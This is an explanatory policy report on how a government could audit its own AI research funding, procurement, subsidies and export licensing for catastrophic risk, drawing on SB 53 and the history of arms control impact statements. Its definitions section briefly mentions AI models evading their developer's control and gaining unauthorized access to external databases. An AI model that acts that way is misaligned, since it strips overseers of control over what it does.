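# How a Government Could Audit Its Own Programs for Their Contribution to Catastrophic AI Risk

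## What would a government be auditing?

A program audit for AI risk is a structured review by a government of how its own spending, purchases and export decisions affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. It differs from two other activities called "AI audits", in which engineers test an AI system for faults or outside reviewers check whether an AI company follows its safety rules. Governments fund AI research, buy AI systems, help pay for chips and data centers, and decide which AI technology may be exported. Any of these activities can make dangerous AI capabilities arrive sooner, but it can also lower the risk, for instance by funding defenses or research on keeping AI under control. An auditor therefore has to count both effects.

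Most of the examples are American because the American record is the most open. Speeding up AI is the declared purpose of federal programs in the United States. In its research priorities for the 2027 budget, the White House (2025) told agencies that their work should secure America's place as the "unrivaled world leader" in emerging technologies, including AI. An auditor who found that federal programs speed up AI would therefore be reporting that they work as intended. The auditor's harder task would be to determine how much of that acceleration goes into dangerous capabilities and how much protection the same money buys.

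### Catastrophic risk and dangerous capabilities

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems, or the loss of human control. Lawmakers have had to be more exact. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the largest AI developers, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

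- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting those used in later fine-tuning. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

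This is a good definition for regulating companies, and an auditor of public programs could borrow most of it, but parts of it fit badly. The law ties the risk to what a developer does with its model, so it does not cover an agency that paid for the underlying research or a state that supplied the computing. It also expressly excludes "Lawful activity of the federal government," which is nearly everything a federal program audit would examine. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are duties for developers.

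The computing threshold is also a poor fit, because a research grant can affect catastrophic risk a great deal without involving anywhere near 10^26 operations. California's legislators noted that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and they ordered a yearly review of the definitions from January 2027.

An auditor would also have to decide which catastrophes count. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the lasting lock-in of an authoritarian regime. The definition in California's SB 53 covers much of the first two. War and lock-in fit it poorly because it concerns single incidents involving one company's model. An auditor who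 adopted it unchanged would therefore miss the catastrophes in which governments would be leading actors.

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could lead to catastrophic harm. One example is cyberattack. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53 a year on, AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. GovAI's other example is models that gained unauthorized access to external databases, which counts as cyberattack if someone told the model to do it and as evading control if no one did. In biology, troubleshooting is a bigger worry than recipes. For example, a model might work out why a novice's virus culture keeps failing and explain the fix.

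Most lists also include the automation of AI research. AI companies already use their models to write code for building the next ones. SB 53 does not include this automation among its three kinds of conduct. It does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is where such automation happens. A program auditor should list it, because a program that speeds up AI research also speeds up the development of the other capabilities.

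Nearly all of these abilities are dual-use, meaning people can use them for both good and harm. For example, attackers and the engineers who repair software use the same skill to find flaws. So knowing that a program "contributes to a dangerous capability" is rarely enough. The auditor also needs to know who gets the ability first, and on what terms.

### Four kinds of program

Research funding includes grants, contracts and the work of government laboratories, such as the Energy Department's Genesis Mission to apply AI to science. A publicly funded discovery about how to make models plan better can reach every AI company in the world the day researchers publish it.

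When a government is a large, dependable customer of an AI company, its spending helps the company finance its next model, and its specifications can influence what that model learns to do.

Subsidies are tax breaks, loans, cheap land and fast permits for chip factories, power plants and data centers. They make computing cheaper or available sooner, so developers can do larger training runs earlier.

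Export policy determines which foreign buyers may purchase advanced chips and related technology. A license can give a foreign developer computing power it lacked, and the sale helps the chipmaker pay for its next design.

All four accounts depend on additionality, the share of an activity that would not have happened without the government program. If a company would have trained the same model at the same time without a subsidy, the subsidy did not change the risk. An auditor cannot rank programs by their budgets, because a small grant may have advanced the field more than a very large purchase did. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from a Washington think tank, puts federal AI research outside defense at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, against more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. But CSIS argues that private research builds on early knowledge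 from public research, and points to decades of federal funding for neural networks, computer vision and language processing. The auditor still needs a list of programs, which is itself hard to get.

### Why the list is hard to make

The most direct attempt at a list uses a keyword search. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, published by the Brookings Institution, collected all new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They found 1,743, from 28 of 441 federal agencies. The government had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, meaning that it had committed itself to pay that much. Their potential value, the most they could come to, was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department held 1,319 of the contracts and 98.9% of the potential value. (It is also where the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company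 Anthropic began.)

These totals cover about two and a half years, from September 2023 to March 2026, rather than one year's budget. The government had committed about eight cents for every dollar of potential value. Most of the potential value lies in contracts where the parties settle the price order by order, so the description that an analyst can search may predate any decision about what to buy. An auditor who reads only the contract often couldn't tell what capability the money will buy.

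Denford and colleagues' previous batch, from January 2022 to September 2023, came to $675 million in obligations. The new total is more than ten times as large, but it covers a longer period, and the monthly rate rose about sevenfold. Some of that increase may come from labeling, because officials have good reason to put "AI" in the description when the White House tells agencies to adopt it.

A keyword search makes mistakes in both directions. It catches a contract for an office chatbot and passes over a contract for "autonomous navigation" or "machine learning" if nobody typed the two letters. Its larger weakness is that much government support never takes the form of a contract:

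- a tax break is money that the treasury does not collect;
- a lease of public land, or a quick permit for a power line, may cost the agency almost nothing;
- an export license moves no public money at all;
- research grants are a separate legal instrument from contracts;
- classified contracts do not appear in public records.

Denford and colleagues acknowledge one of these gaps. They could not work out how much federal spending goes toward data centers, although building AI infrastructure is one of the three pillars of the administration's AI plan.

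New programs also appear in the budget well before they appear in any list of contracts. Defence Blog, a military news site, describes a $4.2 billion item in the Pentagon's 2027 request, "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", that had no funding in 2025 or 2026. All the money would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress approve spending outside the yearly appropriations bills. In the same budget season, GovExec (2026) reported a request of $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, including support for seven AI supercomputers. A contract search would find such programs only after officials had signed the contracts, by which time an auditor's findings could not change much.

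The US government has an official count of its AI research. Federal agencies report their computing research through a joint program called Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), and the White House's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) publishes the totals. The latest totals are in NSTC's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May 2026, a year after the budget request it supplements. NSTC counts AI research in two parts, a core AI category and the AI-related share of other categories such as data management or robotics.

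| Fiscal year | Core AI category ($ million) | AI share of other categories ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025, estimated | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026, requested | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

The last row shows the president's request. NSTC warns that agencies may end up spending a different amount, and that actual spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority areas, so the apparent fall of a third is partly an artifact of using the requested figure.

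The Defense Department and its research agency DARPA account for about 23% of the AI research request, whereas Defense has 98.9% of the potential contract value in the Brookings figures. The largest single agency in the research request is the National Institutes of Health, with about $748 million, most of it in the AI share of other categories. Neither count is wrong, since the Brookings figures cover purchases with a certain word in the description and this one covers research budgets. The overlap between them is unknown. Adding them together would count some money twice and still leave out every subsidy and export license.

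The official count is also incomplete. The National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, both belong to the NITRD program, but neither has a line in the budget tables. Agencies also disagree with the count about their own spending. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget request, gives $655 million for AI, while the NSTC tables add up to $517 million for the same agency and year. NSF's figures show its AI funding rising by 3% between 2024 and the 2026 request, while NSTC's show it falling by 37%. The most likely explanation is that the two offices define "AI research" differently, but an auditor trying to judge whether a program has grown would get opposite answers from two official documents.

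The categories also do not separate research by its effect on risk. NSTC's core AI category combines, in one total, work on planning and reasoning, which makes models more capable, and work on interpretability and control, which helps people understand and steer them. This is probably the most important gap in the lists for a program audit, because a government that doubled its AI research budget could raise the risk, lower it, or leave it unchanged, depending on how it split the money between these two kinds of work, which the published tables do not show.

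### Reviews that look similar

Suppose an agency spends $200 million on an AI coding assistant. One official might check whether the tool protects personal data and whether a bad output could hurt someone. Another might check whether the agency could have got the same work done for less. A program auditor would check whether the $200 million helped the vendor build a model that is better at cyberattacks, how much sooner that model arrived, and whether the agency asked for any security measures in return. The purchase could easily pass the first two checks and do badly on the third.

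The first check falls to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies and issued two memoranda on AI on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), or M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect areas such as civil rights, access to services, human life or critical infrastructure. Agencies must apply minimum risk management practices to these systems and stop using any whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), or M-25-22, governs how agencies buy AI. It directs them to assemble a team from several departments, list the potential risks, protect privacy, avoid dependence on one vendor, and prefer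 American products.

OMB's list includes human life and critical infrastructure, so it overlaps with catastrophic risk. But OMB regulates only harm from the agency's own use of the system, not what the vendor does with the revenue or with the next model. Both memoranda also exempt most basic and applied research, as well as AI that forms part of a national security system. They therefore don't cover whatever portion of the Defense Department's $90.7 billion in potential contracts goes into such systems.

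One provision of M-25-21 does come close to a program auditor's concern. OMB tells agencies to share the AI code they commission, including model weights, across the government, and to release AI code to the public as open source where practicable. Agencies may withhold code if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to national security or public safety. To decide whether to withhold it, an official has to consider what other people might do with something the government paid for. The case is narrow and sharing is the default, but it shows that ordinary administrative rules can include that question.

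The second check is an audit of value for money. The clearest example for AI is a May 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's finances, on the European Commission's efforts since 2018 to build up AI in Europe. The report criticized Europe for moving too slowly. It cited estimates that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The auditors found investment targets vague and outdated, coordination with member states weak, and monitoring unsystematic. Mihails Kozlovs, who led the audit, warned that the winner of the AI race might take everything and urged the EU to move faster. The audit did not cover the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI risks.

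Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the EU spent €600 million less on AI than planned because its research program Horizon Europe started late. That is a failure if the auditor is checking value for money, but an auditor of catastrophic risk could find it good, bad or neither, because the delay may have held back money for making models safer as well as money for making them more capable. To judge, the auditor would need to know which projects the €600 million would have paid for.

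The European Court of Auditors found that the EU lacked an "accurate overview" of the AI projects it funds. Its recommendations, as summarized in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts* (Pingen, 2024), include a consistent system for tagging AI spending across the EU budget and for following projects after they end. The Court wanted to see whether companies turn the research into products. An auditor assessing catastrophic risk could use the same records to see who took up the results and what they built. Much of the cost of such an audit would go into an inventory that budget officials need anyway.

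None of the official reviews described so far audits a government's own programs for AI risk or proposes to. The European auditors examined public programs but not their danger, and OMB's rules deal with danger only where an agency itself uses the AI. California has been the most active on audits, but its audits are of companies. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two newer state laws, one that creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors for AI companies and one that sets up a registry of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend whether independent checks should become mandatory. The state is also moving toward supplying computing itself, through a consortium that SB 53 set up to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

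Among researchers, Barnett and Scher come closer to the idea. For a scenario with light-touch government involvement, they ask, among other things, what officials should be able to see inside private companies and how to keep those companies from racing one another. They also imagine a US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI itself, and ask how such a project could recognize that its own strategy is too dangerous. A program auditor would ask the same question, though this project does not yet exist. Congress once required written answers to that question for actual weapons programs, in arms control impact statements.

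## Has any government reviewed its own programs this way before?

The United States has done this for weapons programs. From November 1975 to April 1994, federal law required the executive branch to attach an arms control impact statement to its budget requests for major weapons programs. Each statement had to cover how the program would affect arms control policy and negotiations with other countries. Before Congress funded a program, officials had to examine the danger it might add, which makes this the closest precedent for auditing government programs for AI risk.

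The original process went badly. Even *Un-Repeal* (Koplow, 2022), a law journal article that argues for bringing the statements back, calls it "a conspicuous failure" that took a great deal of staff time and rarely changed an outcome. The reasons are unusually well documented, and most had little to do with weapons.

### What Congress asked for

Congress wrote the requirement after a House subcommittee reviewed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1974. Congress had created ACDA in 1961, at President Kennedy's request, to run arms control negotiations and to argue for arms control inside the government. Koplow writes in the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* that the agency was small, usually with a staff of 200 to 300, and that its influence depended on how close its director was to the president and the secretary of state. The subcommittee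 thought the agency had lost influence in policy debates. Members of Congress also doubted that the executive branch was fully considering arms control when it planned weapons, and they wanted to see the analysis.

The best record of the early years comes from Staats (1977), in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*. Elmer Staats headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three kinds of program needed a statement:

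- any program for nuclear weapons, or for vehicles and facilities meant mainly to deliver them, whatever it cost;
- any other program for weapons or military facilities with an expected cost above $250 million in total or $50 million in a year;
- any other program "involving weapons systems or technology" that ACDA's director picked out, provided the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee on foreign and military policy, agreed that it could significantly affect arms control.

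The $250 million threshold would be about $1.5 billion in 2026 money.

Congress asked about benefits as well as dangers. A new weapon could help arms control, for example by making a country's forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which would give both sides less reason to shoot first. It could also set off an arms race or make a treaty harder to verify. Many weapons do some of each, and Congress expected reviewers to weigh the two. An AI auditor would similarly have to weigh a program's protective effects against the capabilities it speeds up.

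The law did not specify who should write the statements. In the first year the sponsors wrote them. The Defense Department covered most weapons, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), later part of the Energy Department, covered nuclear warheads. ACDA commented on the drafts, and the NSC settled disagreements. In the second year the agencies could not agree on a procedure, and by November 1976 neither sponsor had produced a draft. An NSC staff member then edited ACDA's internal analyses of the Defense programs into draft statements, which officials from several agencies revised. ERDA went on writing its own.

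### What Congress received

Congress received the first 16 statements from the executive branch in August 1976, though ACDA had counted about 70 programs that seemed to need one. Most were no longer than a paragraph and focused overwhelmingly on the weapon's good points. By then Congress had already authorized the year's defense budget and was about to take its final vote on the money. Some members told Defense and ERDA that the statements did not comply with the law and that the agencies should redo them.

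Officials had an excuse for covering so few programs. The law had passed in late November 1975, when the budget was nearly finished, and a few members of the relevant committees had agreed that it was better to cover a handful of programs thoroughly than to skimp on all of them. But even the programs they covered got only a paragraph each.

The second batch came on time, in January 1977, with 26 statements of a few paragraphs each. The executive branch also sent a list of 76 other programs that met the legal criteria, but it declared that these had no arms control impact on their face. By its own count, 102 programs qualified, and about a quarter of them got a statement. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, responded with the 414-page *Analysis of arms control impact statements* (1977). Its analysts thought roughly half of the 76 programs needed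 statements, as did many programs on neither list.

A year later, Staats's office did its own review of the budget. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) found 300 budget items that met the criteria. The third batch of impact statements covered about half of them.

| Budget year | Sent to Congress | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
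| 1977 | August 1976 | 16 programs | the rest of about 70 that ACDA thought eligible |
| 1978 | January 1977 | 26 programs | 76 programs declared to have no impact |
| 1979 | March 1978 | about half of 300 eligible budget items | the other half |

The units change in the last row, since one program can take up several budget items, so the table can't show whether coverage improved.

Much of the list of 76 is what one would hope to find there, such as a fleet tug, an oiler, spare parts, and replacement ammunition. But it also includes the Short Range Attack Missile, a nuclear weapon that bombers carried for use against military and "urban-industrial targets", and a research program on warhead reentry for future intercontinental missiles. Both look like nuclear weapons programs, which needed a statement whatever their cost. The list also includes research on high-energy laser weapons. Each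 entry describes the program in a line or two and gives no reason for the decision. Anyone who lets an agency clear its own programs as harmless should probably expect a similar list, and would need at least a sentence of reasoning per entry to check it.

The statements that did reach Congress had some value. Staats reprints one from January 1977 on the air-launched cruise missile, a nuclear missile that a bomber releases far from its target. It begins with assurances that the missile is consistent with every American obligation and policy, keeps the bomber force effective, and flies too slowly to be much use in a surprise attack. It then concedes that any treaty limit on the missile's range would be hard to verify, because the owner could extend the range by changing the flight path or the fuel load in ways that no inspector could detect. A member of Congress could have used that to ask,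 for example, whether to wait for the talks then under way with the Soviet Union. The statement itself doesn't pursue the point or offer an alternative design or schedule, and it ends with the advantage that American technology gives over Soviet numbers.

### Why the statements were so thin

Cost was a poor guide to danger. Applied strictly, the thresholds covered the restocking of ordinary ammunition but left out inexpensive programs that could do far more harm. Staats gave the example of chemical and biological weapons. An ACDA official told his auditors that a weapon's bad effects on arms control had nothing to do with its price. The thresholds gave sponsors a reason to split a controversial program into smaller ones, although the auditors found no case of anyone doing so deliberately. The thresholds also led officials to study each program alone, even though a missile's effect might depend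 on the other weapons deployed with it.

ACDA's power to pick out cheaper programs, which should have fixed the first problem, led to no statements in either year, although ACDA wrote internal analyses of several programs it considered significant. When the auditors asked for the second year's list of candidates, ACDA refused to provide it.

The agencies also lacked a useful common test. They agreed to check a program's effect on international negotiations, its consistency with executive branch policy, and its compliance with existing agreements. The second check added almost nothing, since a program in the president's budget is already part of the president's policy. ACDA had drafted sharper questions for its own analysts, such as whether a weapon would make a crisis less stable or raise the level of violence in a war, but it never formally adopted them. Officials argued instead over what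 the law meant by "negotiations." Defense and ERDA held that the word covered only formal talks already in progress, while ACDA and the NSC staff wanted to count future talks that a weapon might rule out. Defense appears to have won, so a technology too new to have any treaty talks would have faced little scrutiny in that part of the analysis.

The lack of a responsible agency made all of this worse. Congress had hoped to strengthen ACDA, but ACDA did not want the job. It depended on Defense for the information it needed in arms control talks, and its officials feared losing that access if they publicly criticized Defense programs. The review was meant to open up information, but it seems to have reduced ACDA's access somewhat. Before the law, Defense officials would answer ACDA's questions over the telephone and send over documents. Afterwards they asked for meetings at which ACDA staff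 had to explain what they wanted and why, and they sometimes let analysts read a document but not take notes. One Defense official disagreed, saying the law gave the department a new reason to keep ACDA well informed.

Defense officials openly said that they disclosed as little as they could because they expected opponents of a weapon to quote its statement against it. One told the auditors that Congress had "asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot" and was now complaining that they hadn't. An ERDA official said that the system asked people "to stack the deck against themselves." Staats was unsympathetic, since Congress had asked for an evenhanded account, not an indictment. But the officials had described their incentives correctly, and asking them to be fair did not change those incentives.

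The missing criteria seem to have damaged the statements at least as much as the lack of an independent author. An author with no agreed list of questions may write a bland statement even if nobody pressures them. Staats's auditors compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with the edited statements. The originals were longer and more detailed, but only a few contained bad news that the final version had dropped. The test isn't decisive because, as Staats pointed out, ACDA might have written differently for Congress than for its own director. He still wanted ACDA in charge, because it knew the subject and was not responsible for the programs.

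Agencies also disagreed about how early to analyze a program. Defense and ERDA wanted to leave out most research, especially work with no application yet. ACDA wanted to analyze a program while it could still influence the design. The House committee's report on the bill supported both sides, since it called for analysis of "seminal" programs with far-reaching implications but also for letting exploratory research go on without heavy paperwork. Staats leaned toward ACDA's position, arguing that officials find it harder to remove a dangerous feature once the design is set. The 1978 follow-up audit found 24 items of conceptual research in the Defense and Energy budgets that met the legal criteria. The same disagreement would come up in almost any audit of AI research grants, since many of them fund work at this early stage.

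ACDA's director testified in April 1977 that the second batch of statements had taken his staff 6,400 hours. That is about 250 hours, or six weeks of one person's work, for each statement of a few paragraphs. Much of that time went into defending ACDA's reading of the law to other agencies. One Defense official reported spending 20% to 30% of his time on the statements over six months. He expected later years to be easier because many statements would need only an update.

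Congress had some part in the failure too. Officials told the auditors that they did not know what Congress wanted the statements for, and by October 1977 no committee had asked ACDA's director to testify about them, although the law gave seven committees that power. Even if one had, Staats doubted that the director could have departed from a position that the administration had already agreed. (The choice of an auditor for AI programs runs into the same difficulty.)

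Staats suggested other ways to get the same information. The executive branch could show Congress the internal studies in which it claimed to have already considered arms control. Congress could do its own analysis from raw program data. Or it could require large federal research projects with possible military uses to set aside a fixed percentage of their money from the start to study their arms control effects. The last idea would apply easily enough to AI research. Its weakness, as Staats recognized, is that it's hard to find someone who understands both the technology and the policy but is detached from the project.

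### The quarrel over civilian technology

Most of the AI programs that an auditor would want to examine are not weapons programs. US agencies disagreed about whether the law covered non-weapons technology almost as soon as it took effect. Its discretionary clause covered programs involving "weapons systems or technology". Defense and ERDA read this as weapons systems or weapons technology, while ACDA read it as weapons systems or technology of any kind.

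On ACDA's reading, the clause could cover research on peaceful nuclear explosions, some space satellites, and laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to enrich uranium for power plants or, with further enrichment, bombs. Laser enrichment is a good example of what worried ACDA. Decades later, when a company planned a commercial plant in North Carolina, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that the method is hard for international inspectors to detect because its facilities are smaller and use less energy than other enrichment plants. ACDA asked for statements on certain nuclear energy research programs for the 1978 budget. The NSC declined, partly because its staff thought the process should exclude civilian and dual-use technology and partly because other committees were already dealing with those programs.

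The Energy Department then asked the Justice Department for a ruling. ACDA believed it could demand a statement on the breeder reactor, a civilian reactor that produces more plutonium than it consumes, because plutonium can also be used in bombs. In *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1978), an opinion dated February 27, the Justice Department sided with the Energy Department. Its lawyers reasoned that the rest of the section dealt only with weapons and military facilities, and that an adjective at the head of a series normally applies to the whole series. They also cited the debates of 1975, when a member of the House proposed that ACDA also report on transfers of nuclear material to foreign countries. Another member objected that this would cover material for peaceful uses, and the presiding officer ruled the amendment out of order because the section concerned "defense systems."

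This is a persuasive reading of the text, but it left a large gap in the policy. A civilian program could bring a weapon closer and still escape review as long as nobody had designed it as a weapon. Under the same rule, very little AI spending outside the Defense Department would need a statement.

Congress closed the gap within six months. *Public Law 95-338* (1978), signed in August, replaced the disputed words with "technology with potential military application or weapons systems". It let the executive branch assess related programs as a group, which addressed one of the complaints about cost thresholds. It also required an unclassified version of every classified statement.

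The new wording would cover a large part of modern AI research. But Congress did not change the other condition. ACDA could still only propose a discretionary program, and the NSC, which had just turned down the civilian programs, still had to agree that the program's impact was significant.

### The later statements and the repeal

In its reply to Staats's draft, the NSC accepted most of his findings and promised to make changes without a new law. ACDA would write the first drafts, and a working group would develop criteria for choosing and analyzing programs. In *Interagency Review of the Fiscal Year 1979 Arms Control Impact Statements*, a speaker for ACDA described the new arrangement. ACDA staff would circulate analyses for comment and rely on the sponsoring agencies for program descriptions and funding figures.

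That reliance was one reason for the gaps GAO found in 1978. The Energy Department had not given ACDA its complete budget. ACDA had also worked from the previous year's budget documents, overlooked some items, and left out others as insignificant. The Energy Department held that its research on inertial confinement fusion, which uses lasers or other beams to crush pellets of fuel, needed no statement, although parts of that work applied to weapons. An AI auditor working from today's incomplete program lists would run into all of these routine administrative failures.

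The statements did get longer. The chapter on intercontinental missiles in the set for the 1982 budget took up about 45 pages. People outside Congress also read them. During the 1979 debate over the MX, a large new nuclear missile, the Federation of American Scientists printed material from the statements in its newsletter and invited readers to use it to judge the case against the missile. Defense officials had been right that critics would quote the statements, though the unclassified versions were partly meant for that. The Air Force still began deploying the MX in 1986.

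ACDA's own position weakened over the same years. In December 1992, the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* described a decade of declining fortunes and poor morale. On April 30, 1994, Congress repealed the duty to prepare statements, and in 1999 it merged ACDA into the State Department.

The part of the law still in force, now titled *Arms control information* in the U.S. Code, requires an agency preparing a budget proposal for a covered program to give the secretary of state "full and timely access to detailed information" about it. The repeal kept the 1978 wording on technology with potential military application. On its face, this would let a secretary of state who believed that a federal AI program could significantly affect arms control or nonproliferation ask for the details today, although nobody would have to analyze them or tell Congress.

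### Environmental impact statements and the courts

Congress had modeled the arms control statements on environmental impact statements, which the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. According to Koplow, environmental impact statements quickly became part of how agencies work and spread over fifty years to state and local governments and other countries, while the arms control statements continued on and off for about fifteen years and then disappeared.

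Environmental statements began in much the same way. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Much more than you ever wanted to know about NEPA* cites research finding that the earliest ones were under ten typewritten pages, and that agencies sent them to Congress, where no one challenged them. That changed when people sued. In 1971 a federal appeals court threw out the procedures that the Atomic Energy Commission had adopted to comply with NEPA. The commission stopped licensing nuclear power plants for 18 months while it rewrote them. After that, an agency that wrote a thin statement risked losing its project.

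The 1975 law barred courts from ordering an agency to produce an arms control statement or reviewing whether one was good enough. Only Congress could enforce the requirement, and it never made a habit of refusing money to programs that lacked a proper statement. In March 1978, Congress also barred courts from reviewing the government's assessments of proliferation risk under its atomic energy laws, in the U.S. Code section *Review of Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statements*.

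Lawsuits probably explain much of the difference, but adding them to the arms control model would have had limits, including cost. The Center for Growth and Opportunity blames litigation for the great length of modern environmental statements, and its *Bringing NEPA Back to Basics* (2023) proposes cutting the requirements so that agencies can act more decisively. Agencies finish only about 100 to 200 full statements a year, a small fraction of federal actions. The law also lets an agency go ahead once it has studied the harm, even if a less harmful option exists.

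The timing of a review also matters. Arms control statements accompanied budget requests, but in 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need not prepare environmental statements for budget requests. A lawsuit is usually effective later, when an agency is about to build something in a particular place. A grant or a tax break for AI may never reach that stage.

Lawsuits over the MX missile show the limits of using courts to enforce environmental review of a weapon. When the Defense Department sent Congress a plan for basing the missile without the required environmental statement, opponents sued. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Friends of the Earth v. Weinberger* (1983), the judge dismissed the claims as moot because Congress had meanwhile rejected that plan, asked for another, and exempted the new one from the requirement. The missile project later produced an environmental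 statement, which opponents also challenged. A district court dismissed that case as a political question unfit for judges, and the opponents appealed to a federal appeals court, for which Bright (1987) wrote the opinion. Even under the stronger model, then, Congress could exempt a weapon it wanted badly enough. A government that believes it is in an AI race might well grant itself the same kind of exemption.

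Koplow wants to revive the arms control statements anyway, with changes borrowed from what has worked elsewhere. He argues that they would establish arms control as part of sound security policy, force more systematic analysis before major decisions, and let Congress and the public take part with better information and early enough to affect the outcome. The first two aims depend on officials taking the analysis seriously, and past experience gives little reason to expect that without outside pressure. There is more evidence for the third. The cruise missile statement put an awkward fact about verification on the record, and the 1979 newsletter shows that critics would use such material once they could read it.

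The executive branch has also failed to take at least one other such demand seriously. When the Senate approved the START nuclear treaty with Moscow, it called for an assessment of how arms control treaties had helped and hurt the United States militarily. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, found that the reply focused on smaller issues and did not include the assessment.

### Reviews of nuclear energy programs and fossil fuel subsidies

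American energy officials have sometimes examined their own civilian programs for proliferation risk, separately from the arms control statements. In 1977 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment asked ERDA to evaluate its laser enrichment work, and ERDA responded with *Uranium Laser Isotope Separation and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The paper became part of a larger study for a Senate committee, so it informed Congress but was not a condition of funding.

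The Energy Department later wrote fuller nonproliferation impact assessments. In December 2008 it published a draft for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a Bush administration plan that included a return to reprocessing spent reactor fuel, which separates out plutonium. The draft compared several fuel cycles, including ones without reprocessing, and accompanied an environmental impact statement on the same choices. This was a better design than that of the arms control statements because readers could compare the alternatives side by side. However, the assessment does not seem to have been decisive. The Obama administration canceled the environmental statement in 2009 after giving up on domestic commercial reprocessing, and the change of president explains that better than the assessment does.

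Reviews of fossil fuel subsidies are closer in form to a review of AI subsidies, since they cover tax breaks and cheap inputs that speed up a harmful activity. In 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, pledged to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the medium term. Members could then volunteer for peer review, in which a government lists its own subsidies and a team from other countries and international organizations comments on the list. China and the United States went first, in 2016, and Germany and Mexico followed in 2017. The G20 had no agreed definition of "inefficient", so each government could largely decide for itself which subsidies to admit to.

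The American list consisted mostly of tax breaks that the Obama administration had already asked Congress to abolish, and Congress kept the main ones for oil and gas drilling. Germany ended its subsidies for hard coal mining in 2018, a year after its review, but it had decided to do so in 2007.

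## How can one tell whether a program speeds up dangerous AI?

An auditor has to judge an AI program by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, although nobody can observe this counterfactual. By the same reasoning, the G20 review gets no credit for the end of Germany's coal subsidies, because Germany would have ended them anyway.

This is a bigger problem for AI than for most technologies because private companies spend far more on it than governments do. By CSIS's figures, federal spending on AI research outside defense equals about 3% of private AI investment. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for $16 billion of such research by fiscal year 2025, and the government spent about a fifth of that. CSIS argues that public and private research are complements, so public money leads companies to spend more of their own. If so,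 a program audit could find effects worth reporting even though the government's share is small. Economists have tested CSIS's claim on other technologies.

### Does public money add to private research?

An auditor can express additionality as a number. It is 0 if companies would have done all the work without the program, and 1 if each public dollar pays for a dollar of extra work. It can be above 1 if public money leads companies to spend more themselves, which economists call crowding in. This may happen because the government has paid for an expensive laboratory that companies can also use, because its research gives them ideas, or because they could not borrow enough on their own.

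Crowding out, the opposite effect, is likely when specialists are scarce, since a government that pays for more AI engineers may only push up salaries and take people away from company projects.

The broadest evidence comes from military research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines how companies change their own research spending after the government funds more research in their industry. It uses data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple correlation would mislead, because governments may favor industries that are already growing quickly. The study therefore predicts each industry's funding from the national defense research budget and a fixed share for that industry, and uses only those predicted changes. When a war or a terrorist attack raises the budget, research funding rises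 much more in aerospace than in textiles, for reasons that have little to do with how promising either industry is.

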